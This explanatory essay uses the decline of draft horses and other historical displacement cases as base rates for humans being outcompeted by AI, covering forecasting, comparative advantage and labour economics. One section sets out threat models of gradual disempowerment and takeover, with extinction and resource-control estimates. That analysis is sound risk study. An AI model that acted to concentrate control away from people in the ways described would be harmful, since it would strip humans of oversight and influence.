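# Historical displacement cases as base rates for humans being outcompeted by AI

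## Base rates and what it means to be outcompeted

Displacement is the loss of a role to a cheaper or better competitor, whatever happens to the displaced party afterwards. Draft horses lost their place on farms to the tractor, and landed families lost much of their standing to industrial fortunes. People estimating how likely humans are to lose their economic and political importance to artificial intelligence (AI) often start with cases like these and count how many of the displaced recovered, shrank or vanished. Such cases are evidence about competition and have little bearing on the separate question of whether an AI might deliberately seize power.

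One side of the dispute over these cases points out that human labour has survived every machine so far. The other replies that horses also survived every machine before the one that replaced them.

The evidence so far is mostly reassuring. Reuters Breakingviews' *Τα καλά, τα κακά και τα άσχημα της οικονομικής επίδρασης της AI* (2026), a column published in Greek on the economic effects of AI, cites a recent review in which most data sets showed little sign of job losses or falling wages across the US economy. Some economists expect this to continue however good the machines become. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, flatly denies that machines will do everything. He relies on comparative advantage, which belongs to the producer who gives up the least other output to do a task, even if that producer is worse at every task.

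In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief drew the opposite lesson from horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that horses kept their work through the ages of canals and railways and lost it only to the internal combustion engine. The engine became a general substitute, meaning a replacement that can take over nearly every productive role of what it replaces. In August 2026, Kyunghyang Shinmun's *우리는 말(馬)이 아니다* ("We are not horses") repeated the common reply that horses had a single job, while people have thousands and can retrain. But horses had several jobs, on farms, on roads and in war, so horses and people differ in this only by degree.

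In 1900, horses had remained in use despite every machine introduced until then, and the same is true of human workers today. This record is evidence that human workers will continue to be needed, but it would look the same if they were about to be displaced.

### Forecasting from similar cases

Both sides are reasoning from a reference class, a set of past events judged similar enough to a new event to be informative about it. A base rate is the share of cases in a reference class that had a given outcome. A prior is the probability a forecaster holds before weighing evidence about the new case, and it often comes from a base rate. Forecasters take the outside view when they predict from the record of similar cases instead of from the details of the case at hand.

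In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how much longer the work would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years, with most around two. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox estimated that about 40 percent had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten.

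The similar teams are the reference class, and their base rate of failure is 40 percent, or odds of 4 to 6. Fox also judged Kahneman's team to be slightly below average, and this evidence about the particular case should change the estimate. Kahneman says only that the outlook was a little worse than the baseline, but an invented figure shows how the adjustment works. Suppose that teams that go on to fail look slightly below average 1.5 times as often as teams that go on to finish. Multiplying the odds of 4 to 6 by 1.5 gives 6 to 6, so the chance of failure rises from 40 to 50 percent. The estimate still depends mostly on the base rate, which nobody had considered until Kahneman asked.

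The team took eight years. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy here a fluke, not proof of the method. Students show the same error on a smaller scale. *Outside view*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a group in Japan who expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it.

Kahneman's recommendation depends on the forecaster choosing the reference class properly. *The outside view* quotes a 2003 description of the procedure by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. The forecaster picks a class of past cases, finds how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new case at a suitable point in that distribution. Choosing the class is easy for a textbook but is most of the difficulty for AI, and some critics doubt that any class fits. A simpler mistake is to use the base rate for one outcome to predict another. Fox's teams had one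 rate of outright failure and a separate range of finishing times, and neither could have been used in place of the other. "Outcompeted" can likewise mean several outcomes, and each needs its own base rate.

### Five kinds of loss

A group that loses to a competitor may lose a task, a livelihood, a share of total income, a say over decisions, or its existence. Forecasts about AI often fail to distinguish these losses, although many groups in history have suffered one without going on to suffer the next.

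Bank tellers lost tasks to the cash machine but kept their livelihoods for decades. Vanguard's chief economist, writing in Fortune (2026), explains that the machines took over routine work and somewhat reduced the number of tellers each branch needed. They also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and US teller employment stayed broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. A case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School reports that teller jobs rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010. The two accounts agree only if most of that growth came in the 1970s.

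The teller example has aged badly. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes the writer David Oks, who objects that the familiar story might have been true in 2000 or 2005, but that teller employment has since fallen sharply. Tellers would count as survivors in a tally that stopped in 2005, but probably not in one made now. Newer cases call for the same caution. Reuters Breakingviews notes that the number of US radiologists has grown by almost 20 percent since 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would become redundant. His forecast has failed so far, but ten years is short compared with the time it took for teller employment to fall.

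Chess is a cleaner example because machines have completely surpassed humans at the task itself. *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out that engines play far better than the best humans and cost much less, yet top players still have jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) similarly predicts that AI may take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

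Many livelihoods can disappear without workers as a whole becoming poorer. American employment moved from farms to factories and then to services, which ended many ways of earning a living. Yet median US earnings rose by about 50 percent between 1974 and 2022, according to *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports a smaller gain, with median real wages barely above their 1979 level. The two start from different years and may measure different things, but neither reports a fall. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US labour share, the part of total income paid to human workers, stayed at about 60 percent for more than a century while machines took over one task after another.

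Workers can become richer even as labour's share of income falls. If total income is 100 and workers receive 60 percent, they have 60. If income triples while their share halves to 30 percent, they have 90, which is 50 percent more than before. A forecast of rising living standards and a forecast of a falling labour share could therefore both be right, even though they appear to contradict each other.

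People can also lose their income from work without losing political influence. Retired people earn no wages and live on savings, investments and public pensions, but they can still vote. They are an imperfect model for a whole population without work, because workers' taxes pay for many of those pensions and those workers expect to draw a pension themselves. Conversely, people in rentier states, which are funded by oil or other resources instead of taxes on their citizens, may be comfortable but have little political influence. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a partial guide to what happens when a government does not need its people's work. The five losses therefore do not follow a fixed sequence that every group goes through.

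Loss of influence is the hardest of the five to count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats human influence as a scale from 0, no meaningful agency, to 1, strong and effective influence. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose strong and effective influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. The paper concedes that any score depends on value judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests are represented. It also distinguishes disempowerment from extinction, since humans might stay numerous and prosperous while having no meaningful say in where civilisation goes. As a historical example of this difference, Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples who were pushed to the political margins but whose cultures still thrive.

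Some displaced groups died out. Many species of megafauna, the large animals of prehistory, disappeared soon after humans arrived in their habitats. Horses survived, but by 1960 their numbers in the United States were 85 percent below their peak.

Estimates can differ widely depending on which outcome is chosen. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that exceeds human ability in all areas, and estimated two outcomes separately. His averages ran from about 0.03 to 4 percent for human extinction by 2070, depending on how he combined the classes, and from about 16 to 26 percent for the share of present human resources that AGI would come to control. Using the resource figure as an estimate of extinction would give a number at least four times higher than his own. He describes the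 exercise as rough and full of judgment calls, but the gap between the two results is larger than most adjustments a critic might propose to either.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

People who reason from these cases worry most about humans losing influence, and *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the fullest argument for expecting this. The title refers to the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step as institutions come to depend on AI instead of people. A shorter version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), appeared at a machine-learning conference the same year. A profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, breaks the reasoning into six claims.

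It starts from the observation that economies and governments have mostly served human interests. Despite wars and pollution, people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived over the long run. Votes and consumer spending help explain this, as does these systems' dependence on human labour and thought. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, whatever its rulers feel about them.

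AI weakens that reason wherever it becomes the cheaper or better way to get work done. A state that draws most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Firms and governments cannot easily refuse to replace people, because those that keep people in roles machines fill better fall behind those that do not. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of the proceeds on shaping laws and public opinion, which weakens the means by which people might have protected their position. In the extreme case, people lose their influence permanently, and Kulveit and colleagues think that extinction could follow, since keeping humans flourishing takes a lot of resources that could be put to other uses.

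Humans could lose control to AI systems without any of those systems rebelling. In the scenario that 80,000 Hours sketches, a financial firm adopts a trading system because it beats human traders, and politicians take on AI advisers because the advisers help them win. These early adopters gain power. Later, a board tries to overrule its AI's strategy and the share price falls, and officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains why this can happen without anyone noticing a moment of decision. Humanity as a whole has no central authority and no explicit objectives, so it can lose control as local delegations add up, many of them sensible for the people who make them.

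Much depends on how far people's comfort and influence have rested on the need for their work. If votes, courts and property rights would still bind institutions after human work had lost its value, people could lose much of their standing in the labour market and keep both their comfort and their influence, much as retired people do. If those protections have depended on the need for workers and taxpayers, they may weaken just when people have nothing else to rely on. Kulveit and colleagues take the second view. 80,000 Hours lists several other grounds for doubt: advanced AI may help people solve the problem as it arises, systems that are not scheming may be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and a future in which humans have less control might still be a good one. The organisation says it feels very uncertain about how likely any of these scenarios is.

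### An outcome without a direct precedent

History cannot settle the disagreement directly, because every society on record has relied on people to grow its food, staff its offices and fight its wars. Particular groups became dispensable, but the systems that displaced them still ran on other people. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that nobody has seen what institutions do when they don't need human participation. This is a reason for less confidence on both sides. The long record of institutions serving people comes entirely from periods when they needed people, so it cannot show how much of that service depended on the need. There is also no case in which the need went away and institutions stopped serving anyone.

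Freitas-Groff accepts that superhuman AGI is in a real sense unprecedented, but he still prefers to start with loosely fitting historical cases than to abandon base rates and judge the argument on its merits. He argues that people are poor at judging small probabilities unaided, and that a rough anchor from history at least shows which comparisons someone must rely on to reach a high or a low number. His estimate is imprecise because he has no class of cases for permanent disempowerment, so he places the risk somewhere between his figures for extinction and for control of resources. On his averages, that could be anywhere from a small fraction of one percent to about a quarter.

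Each of these precedents matches only part of the case of humans being outcompeted by AI. Horses faced a general substitute, but they had no property, no votes and no way to retrain. Displaced workers had at least some of those protections, and they usually faced a machine that could do their own job and few others. Landed aristocrats had wealth and political power when industry overtook them, but those who gained at their expense were also human.

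## How draft horses lost their work

Draft horses stayed in demand after canals and steam engines arrived because each took over only some of their work, and the extra trade it created needed horses for the rest. Over about half a century, motor vehicles and tractors took over the rest.

### Canals and railways

England's great age of canals began around 1750. A horse towing a boat can move about 50 times as much weight as a horse pulling a cart. Cheaper transport led people to send far more goods, and demand for horses in the economy as a whole held steady or grew. Some observers had concluded that transport would soon need far fewer horses, as it would have if the quantity of goods had stayed fixed. Canal traffic would have had to grow about fiftyfold to employ as many horses on those routes as before, and it is hard to say whether it did.

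Steam competed with horses more directly. James Watt coined the term "horsepower" to help sell his engines, and DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, points out that the engines could replace a customer's horses but could not make them more productive. Horses that drove machinery were therefore losing work to steam long before the total number of horses fell. By contrast, each better engine made coal miners' work more valuable until oil replaced coal.

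Railways hit the stagecoach hardest. According to *A horse-drawn society?* (2008), a history post drawing on the work of historian F.M.L. Thompson, 29 coaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, the year the railway between them opened. Four remained a year later, and one by 1833. A leading coach owner called it "annihilation". According to an early account of the line on The Peel Web, a history site, the surviving coach mostly carried parcels. Doncaster, a staging post for coaches, had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845, five years after the railway reached it. Property there lost 25 to 30 percent of its value.

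Another coach owner, George Sherman, was more hopeful. In 1839 he predicted that horses would find as much employment as ever, because so many omnibuses and cabs were appearing on the streets. Their employment actually grew, because trains ran only between stations and horses had to carry passengers and freight to and from the stations. Between 1851 and 1901, the number of horses in British commercial passenger transport rose from 103,000 to 464,000, and the number pulling freight rose from 161,000 to 702,000, more than a fourfold increase overall. Horses also became more expensive. One railway company paid £44 10s for a horse in 1867 and £54 17s for the same type five years later, a rise of 23 percent.

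The railway companies used many horses themselves. According to *The Fall of the Railway Horse* (2016), the number of railway-owned horses in Britain peaked at 27,826 in 1913. They made road deliveries and moved wagons around the yards. Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old* (2008) notes that the use of horses for transport in Britain, then the most industrialised country in the world, peaked in the early twentieth century rather than the early nineteenth. The historian Anne Norton Greene, whose work The Victorian Web reviews, describes a "symbiosis between steam and horses". In the United States, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Labor in the Second Machine Age*.

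The railway created new work around its stations, but most of it was outside Doncaster, so it did not help the coach horses there. It helped horses as a group only because nothing else could yet do short-distance haulage at a reasonable price.

### From limited tractor to general substitute

City horses lost their work first. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) cites estimates that the United States had about 3.45 million horses off farms in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. The cropland that fed off-farm horses and mules also shrank, from 14 million acres in 1915 to 2 million in 1930, so the collapse was real. Its exact timing is uncertain, because the steep drop between 1920 and 1925 may partly reflect a change in the method of counting.

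Farm horses kept their work longer because early tractors could do only part of it. The petrol tractors of the 1900s were enormous and resembled the earlier steam ploughs. They could plough, harrow and drive stationary equipment by a belt, but they could not weed between rows of growing crops or power an implement towed behind them. In a 1915 sales booklet, the manufacturer International Harvester assured farmers that "some horses will always have to be kept" for the light jobs. The company was selling tractors, so it had no obvious reason to overstate the need for horses, and the statement was accurate for the tractors of 1915.

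Engineers then removed the limitations one at a time. The Bull of 1913 was the first small and agile tractor, and Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first mass-produced one. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 mattered most for the horse because it was the first general-purpose tractor that could cultivate among growing row crops. It was also among the first with a power take-off, a shaft that passes the engine's power directly to the implement in tow. In 1932 Allis-Chalmers introduced air-filled rubber tyres on its new models. The tyres made tractors practical for hauling, which had been a job for horses, and in some uses raised pulling efficiency by as much as 50 percent. Within six years, 95 percent of new American tractors had them.

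Smaller changes, such as better air filters, also mattered. Roy Bainer, an agricultural engineer and early tractor owner, recalled that before these filters his tractors lost power and needed a valve job within a year. General-purpose tractors rose from 38 percent of tractor sales in 1935 to 85 percent in 1940, which suggests that farmers had been waiting for a machine that could do more of the work.

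Even so, a farmer in 1940 could have believed the 1915 booklet. That year, 53.0 percent of American farms had horses or mules but no tractor, 18.6 percent had both, and only 4.5 percent had a tractor but neither horses nor mules. The remaining 23.9 percent had none of these, and many of them probably hired someone with a tractor. About four-fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. Olmstead and Rhode attribute this mostly to work that tractors still could not do, but conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses. By 1954, the share of farms with only tractors had risen to 37.6 percent, and the share with only horses or mules had fallen to 17.4 percent.

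Falling horse prices also slowed the change, though neither they nor cheap feed prevented it. The real price of a mature horse in 1925 was less than half its 1915 level, which let horses compete with tractors for a few more years. Prices fell even in the East South Central states, such as Alabama and Mississippi, where only 1.3 percent of farms reported a tractor in 1925. Horse prices there had halved since 1920 because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their animals. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South to keep them off the local market.

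Tractors supplied about 11 percent of the pulling capacity on American farms in 1920, 40 percent in 1930, 65 percent in 1940 and 97 percent in 1960.

### Counting the horses

Writers who use the horse as a warning cite different population figures, mostly because they count different animals in different years.

| Number | Year | Animals counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 21 million | 1900 | US horses and mules | Brynjolfsson and McAfee |
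| 3.45 million | 1910 | US horses off farms | Olmstead and Rhode |
| 26.7 million | 1918 (peak) | All US farm horses and mules, including young animals | Olmstead and Rhode |
| 20.7 million | 1923 (peak) | US farm horses and mules aged three and over | Olmstead and Rhode |
| 3 million | 1960 | US horses | Brynjolfsson and McAfee |

The figure of 21 million is therefore a count for 1900, when numbers were still rising, and not a peak. It is close to the later peak for working-age animals alone. The peak total, including city horses, must have been higher than any number in the table. Adding the off-farm estimates for 1910 and 1920 to the farm peak of 1918 suggests roughly 29 or 30 million animals. Peter Turchin, who studies the rise and fall of societies, attributes the figures for the fall from 21 million to 3 million to Wassily Leontief, but his footnote cites an article by Brynjolfsson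 and McAfee.

The percentages differ for the same reason. A fall from 21 million to 3 million is 86 percent, close to the 85 percent that some accounts give for 1960. Olmstead and Rhode put the number of draft animals below 3 million by that year, at least 89 percent below the 1918 peak. A common figure for 1950 is 70 percent below the peak, which would leave about 8 million animals.

In his short essay *Horses* (December 2025), Andy Jones says that 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950, but Olmstead and Rhode's estimates imply a smaller loss. They estimate that farm animals supplied 16.5 million horsepower in 1930 and 7.7 million in 1950, a fall of 53 percent. Their estimates work out at about one horsepower per working animal, so the number at work roughly halved. A loss of 90 percent is about right for the period from 1918 to 1960, which is about twice as long.

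Horses alone do not supply a base rate, because they are one population that lost its work once. A forecaster could count technologies instead. Canals, railways and stationary steam engines left horses employed, while the internal combustion engine did not, which gives a rate of one in four. The rate becomes one in three if railways and stationary steam engines are treated as a single technology.

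### What became of the animals

Horse numbers in the United States fell largely because breeders stopped replacing the animals that died. Turchin calls the decline "essentially, horse genocide" and imagines the animals on their way to the glue factory, which is misleading for the United States. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only 19,000, or 6 percent. The share rose later in the decade and in the early 1950s but stayed below half. These figures are a minimum because they leave out any slaughter outside inspected plants. Still, many farmers were attached to their horses and kept the old ones after buying a tractor.

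Horses fared worse in Britain. In 1952, the animal charity Blue Cross estimated that 719,500 farm horses had gone to slaughter since 1939, according to Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse*. The charity also estimated that the whole equine population had fallen by 1.5 million over 14 years, so slaughtered farm horses would account for nearly half of the fall.

The number of horses in America later rose again. A government survey counted 5.3 million horses and other equines at the start of 1999, well above the level of 1960. Owners kept almost all of them for recreation, which depended on people liking horses and having money to spend on them. Both the United States and Britain mechanised early, so these figures are weak evidence of how many horses still work elsewhere.

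### Leontief's comparison with workers

Leontief first compared workers with horses in 1966, and he returned to the comparison for almost two decades. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he used it to show that output per worker, the usual measure of productivity, can badly mislead. Suppose a district harvests 1,000 tonnes of grain every year while tractors reduce its horses from 100 to 10. Output per horse rises from 10 tonnes to 100, even though the horses contribute less and less to the harvest. Telephone operators likewise looked more and more productive as automatic switchboards replaced them. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that employers need workers more than before.

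In September 1982 he made the wider argument in *The Distribution of Work and Income*, published in Scientific American. In a 1983 chapter for the US National Academy of Engineering, reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), he argued that earlier machines had replaced muscle but still needed people to guide them, which made mental work more valuable and raised wages. Computers were now taking over the mental work. A machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that worker, like the horse, had no guarantee of a new job elsewhere. Accepting lower wages would only delay the replacement, as cutting horses' oat rations might have delayed the switch to tractors.

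Leontief also explained why job losses from computers might stay hidden for a long time. As people grow richer, they spend more on services, which creates jobs while computers remove others. He expected this shift to services to slow once they made up 60, 70 or even 90 percent of output, after which the job losses would begin to outweigh the gains. He thought creative imagination was an exception, but that few people's creative work reaches a wide public.

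He did not expect workers to end up like horses, because workers can vote. If horses had been able to join a political party, he wrote, Congress could have kept the 20 million unemployed ones on pasture, perhaps with money from the defence budget. He proposed shorter working hours for people, with payments to make up the lost income. The average week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but had hardly changed since.

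The unemployment Leontief feared has not happened. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), by the economist Timothy Taylor, compares his forecast with the record. Leontief had seen unemployment rise from one business cycle to the next, and the US rate passed 10 percent in the month his 1982 article appeared. But the rate was later at or below 5.5 percent for periods in the late 1980s, the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, and again from February 2015. By 2019 it was at its lowest level since the 1960s, and the jump during the 2020 pandemic was brief. Median real wages did not fall either.

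Taylor thinks Leontief was more accurate about inequality, which has grown, along with the difficulties of low-skilled workers. The unemployment rate also excludes people who have stopped looking for work. Turchin notes that the share of American men aged 25 to 54 in the labour force has fallen by nearly 10 percent from its peak in the late 1960s, and that real wages of men without college degrees have stagnated since the late 1970s. He blames the loss of workers' bargaining power more than technology, so these figures at most partly support Leontief.

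Leontief's example of a painless transition came from farming. An Iowa family that mechanised worked far fewer hours than its grandparents and might have earned less in wages, but it lived better because it owned the machines. Taylor objects that this describes only the families who stayed. Farming employed 25 to 30 percent of American workers in the early 1930s and 2 to 3 percent in 1982, and he estimates that about 90 percent of the family's neighbours had left.

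Unemployment has been mostly low for more than forty years since 1982, which is evidence against Leontief's belief that the turning point had already come by then. This record is weaker evidence about what would happen if machines could replace people in general, because computers in those decades could do only some of what workers did.

### Was the change sudden?

Jones was one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and *Horses* began as a five-minute talk in the summer of 2025. He says that engines improved steadily, by about 20 percent a decade for 200 years, but matched horses suddenly. Horses were unaffected for the first 120 years, by his account, and then vanished within two decades. The worry is that AI could also improve steadily for years with little effect on employment, and then replace people very quickly.

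The claim about steady progress is roughly right for steam. DeLong gives the thermal efficiency of steam engines, the share of a fuel's heat that becomes useful work, as 0.5 percent around 1750, 2 percent in 1800, 10 percent in 1850 and 20 percent in 1900. Efficiency therefore grew about 32 percent a decade in the first half-century, 38 percent in the next and 15 percent in the last. By this measure, steam engines were improving more slowly than before when horses were about to lose their work. A different kind of engine replaced the horses, and on farms it also needed the power take-off and rubber tyres. Extending the efficiency curve in 1900 would not have shown when horses would stop being used for work.

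The claim that horses lost their work suddenly fits some cases better than others. Coaches between Liverpool and Manchester disappeared in about three years, well within the period when horses were supposedly unaffected. Horses disappeared from American cities in about fifteen years. The working power of farm animals shrank by 22 percent in the 1920s, 18 percent in the 1930s, 43 percent in the 1940s and 61 percent in the 1950s. That decline accelerated, but it took forty years. British railways still had 9,077 horses in 1945 and retired the last one in 1967.

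Breeders reacted much faster than these totals suggest. Olmstead and Rhode divide the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising one. When this ratio is below one, buying a horse is cheaper than raising one, and breeding is unprofitable. They estimate that a lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the proportion of colts in the herd by about 7 to 9 percent. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, for breeding mules) peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen to less than a third of that level by the mid-1920s. By then horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of new investment in farm power in most years, although they still did most of the farm work.

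The total fell slowly partly because horses live a long time. Their average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935, as farmers kept using animals that nobody was replacing. In 1925, the stallion registers would have given a forecaster better early warning than the total number of horses. The human equivalent would be hiring and training, since employers can stop taking on new people years before they dismiss the ones they have.

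Jones's evidence about AI comes from his own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. That December, Anthropic's model Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80 percent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. He adds that this was only part of his job, so it is closer to the loss of the Liverpool coaches than to the loss of farm work altogether. The number of questions grew much as canal traffic had when transport became cheaper, but the extra canal traffic still needed horses, whereas Claude answered the extra questions itself.

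## Why comparative advantage did not keep horses employed

Economists who expect people to keep their jobs often rely on comparative advantage, because it does not require people to be better than machines at anything. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) review two centuries of fears about machinery and conclude that most workers will still have useful tasks even when robots can do far more than robots do now. They call it "nonsensical" to suppose that machines could have both an absolute and a comparative advantage over people in every activity.

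Hendrickson makes the same case with two growers. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up 2 carrots for each banana while Adam gives up 4, so she should grow bananas and he should grow carrots. Then Adam discovers a technology that lets him grow ten times as much, 80 carrots or 20 bananas. He is now far better than Betty at both, but he still gives up 4 carrots for each banana, so Betty should keep growing bananas. In Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, a master weaver likewise leaves an apprentice to wind the bobbins. The master would wind them faster, but would give up more cloth for every hour away from the loom.

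Mokyr and colleagues are right that no producer can have the comparative advantage in both of two goods, since someone who gives up fewer carrots for each banana must give up more bananas for each carrot. But this is as true of horses and tractors as it is of people and robots. In *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012), the economist Tyler Cowen asked his readers where exactly the model fails. In *What would "peak human" look like?*, DeLong answered Mokyr and colleagues by replacing the workers in their argument with horses. A century ago, he wrote, an economist could have promised that most horses would still have useful tasks. He argues that horses lost their work because, at the margin, a horse was not worth its feed and care.

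### The value of a horse's day

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows how this can happen. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing.

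A farmer with one horse and one tractor has 3 acres to plough every day and can sell any spare hauling. If the tractor does all the ploughing, it needs three-fifths of the day and can haul 20 ton-miles in the rest. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor needs only two-fifths of the day and can haul 30 ton-miles. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles by ploughing but would add only 5 by hauling.

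Whether the farmer should keep the horse depends on the price of hauling and the cost of keep, meaning the cost of maintaining a worker, human or animal. Suppose a tractor costs 4 dollars a day, and competition between tractor owners pushes the price of hauling down to the tractor's cost of 8 cents per ton-mile. The horse's 10 ton-miles are then worth 80 cents. If its keep costs 50 cents, the farmer gains 30 cents a day by having it.

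Now suppose a new tractor does twice as much of either job for the same 4 dollars. Because the tractor has improved equally at both jobs, a horse that ploughs an acre still frees it to haul 10 ton-miles, but the price of hauling has halved.

| | First tractor | Improved tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor's daily output | 5 acres or 50 ton-miles | 10 acres or 100 ton-miles |
| Hauling the horse frees by ploughing 1 acre | 10 ton-miles | 10 ton-miles |
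| Price of hauling | 8 cents per ton-mile | 4 cents per ton-mile |
| Value of the horse's day | 80 cents | 40 cents |
| Cost of keep | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Farmer's gain or loss | 30 cents gain | 10 cents loss |

The horse ploughs as much as before and has the same comparative advantage, but the farmer is now better off without it.

Hendrickson's general rule for people and AI leads to the same result. He writes w for the wage, c for the price of a unit of computing power, and L(j) and A(j) for the productivity of workers and of AI at task j. Workers should do the task whenever w/L(j) is less than c/A(j), that is, whenever w is below c × L(j)/A(j). For the horse and the first tractor, this ceiling is 4 dollars × 1/5, or 80 cents, for ploughing and 4 dollars × 5/50, or 40 cents, for hauling. The ceiling is always above zero, so there is always some wage at which a worker is worth hiring,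 but that wage may be less than the cost of the worker's keep.

In *On comparative advantage and AGI*, Charles Dillon points out that comparative advantage shows who should do which task to maximise output, but does not determine what anyone earns. He notes that around 20 percent of people in Africa are undernourished today, although comparative advantage applies to them too. War and failed harvests cause some of that hunger, so the figure is only weak evidence about wages. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that comparative advantage does not determine the number of jobs or how the gains are distributed either.

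Hendrickson replies that prices will adjust. As AI improves, firms will want more computing power, which will push up c. In the tractor example, if the improved machine had cost 8 dollars a day instead of 4, the horse's work would still have been worth 80 cents. But manufacturers could build more tractors, so a shortage was unlikely to keep their price high for long. A reader commenting on *What about the horses?* thinks AI will be even easier to multiply. The reader estimates that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and 300,000 dollars, while starting another AI worker takes about 20 minutes.

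Each AI worker still needs a computer to run on, so the effect on human jobs depends heavily on how quickly the supply of chips and electricity can grow. Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that people will keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres can use. Without such limits, he worries less about AI taking every job than about it using up the land and energy people need for food and housing. Their living costs could then rise just as their wages were being pushed down.

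### Cheaper feed

Tractors also made horses cheaper to keep, which should have helped them. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. A reader commenting on *Learning (more) from horse employment history* pointed out that a horse could presumably plough as much land as ever, so the value of its work must have fallen even faster than the price of feed, and asked whether it had. Tim H., who wrote the essay, conceded that this needed explaining and suggested that the explanation was the other costs of keeping a horse, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time.

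*Cost of Work Horses on California Farms*, an agricultural bulletin, lists many costs of keeping a work horse, including shoeing, veterinary services, taxes, insurance, shelter, harness, interest on the money invested in it, and an allowance for its ageing and possible death. It then subtracts the income from outside work, manure and foals.

In the tractor example, suppose feed makes up half of the 50 cents a day it costs to keep the horse. If the price of feed halves, the total falls to 37.5 cents, so after the tractor's improvement the farmer gains 2.5 cents a day from the horse instead of losing 10. But if the tractor's output doubles again, the horse's day is worth only 20 cents. Even free feed would not make the horse worth keeping then, because the other costs are 25 cents a day.

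This explanation is plausible, but Tim H. guessed that the other costs had stayed roughly stable. His estimate that feed was half or less of the daily cost came from an AI chatbot.

Land is harder to account for. Farm Collector's *Farming with Horses* quotes an estimate that each horse needed about 5 acres of productive land for its oats, hay, fodder and straw. A farmer who bought a tractor could plant those acres with a crop to sell, so keeping a horse meant giving up that crop. For a farmer who bought hay, the price already included the cost of the land, so it should not be counted again. Another reader in the discussion noted that cattle and sheep would eat much of the hay that horses no longer needed, which would limit how far its price could fall.

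Horses also had to eat on days when they did no work. A horse that costs 50 cents a day and works one day in three costs $1.50 per working day. Farmers needed spare teams too, because a typical horse could work at most six hours a day and bad weather left less time for the work. Tim H. counts the low cost of an idle tractor as one of its main advantages, but *Horse, Machine, and Cost*, a 1930 New Zealand newspaper article, argues that interest and depreciation on an idle machine could cost as much as feeding a horse. On a small farm with little work for a tractor, the horse could still be the cheaper choice.

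A grown horse is worth keeping as long as its work covers its upkeep, but breeding a replacement pays only if the work also covers the cost of raising it. This helps explain Olmstead and Rhode's finding that breeders cut back much faster than the total number of horses fell. The number of American farm horses and mules fell only 11.6 percent between 1920 and 1925, according to *The Horse Situation* in Minnesota Farm Management Service Notes.

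Horses may also have become less productive away from the farm. One reader observed that towns had rebuilt their roads for cars and no longer had places to tie up a horse. Similarly, someone whose job is mostly communicating with colleagues might get less done once nearly all of them are AI systems.

### Horses could not refuse to trade

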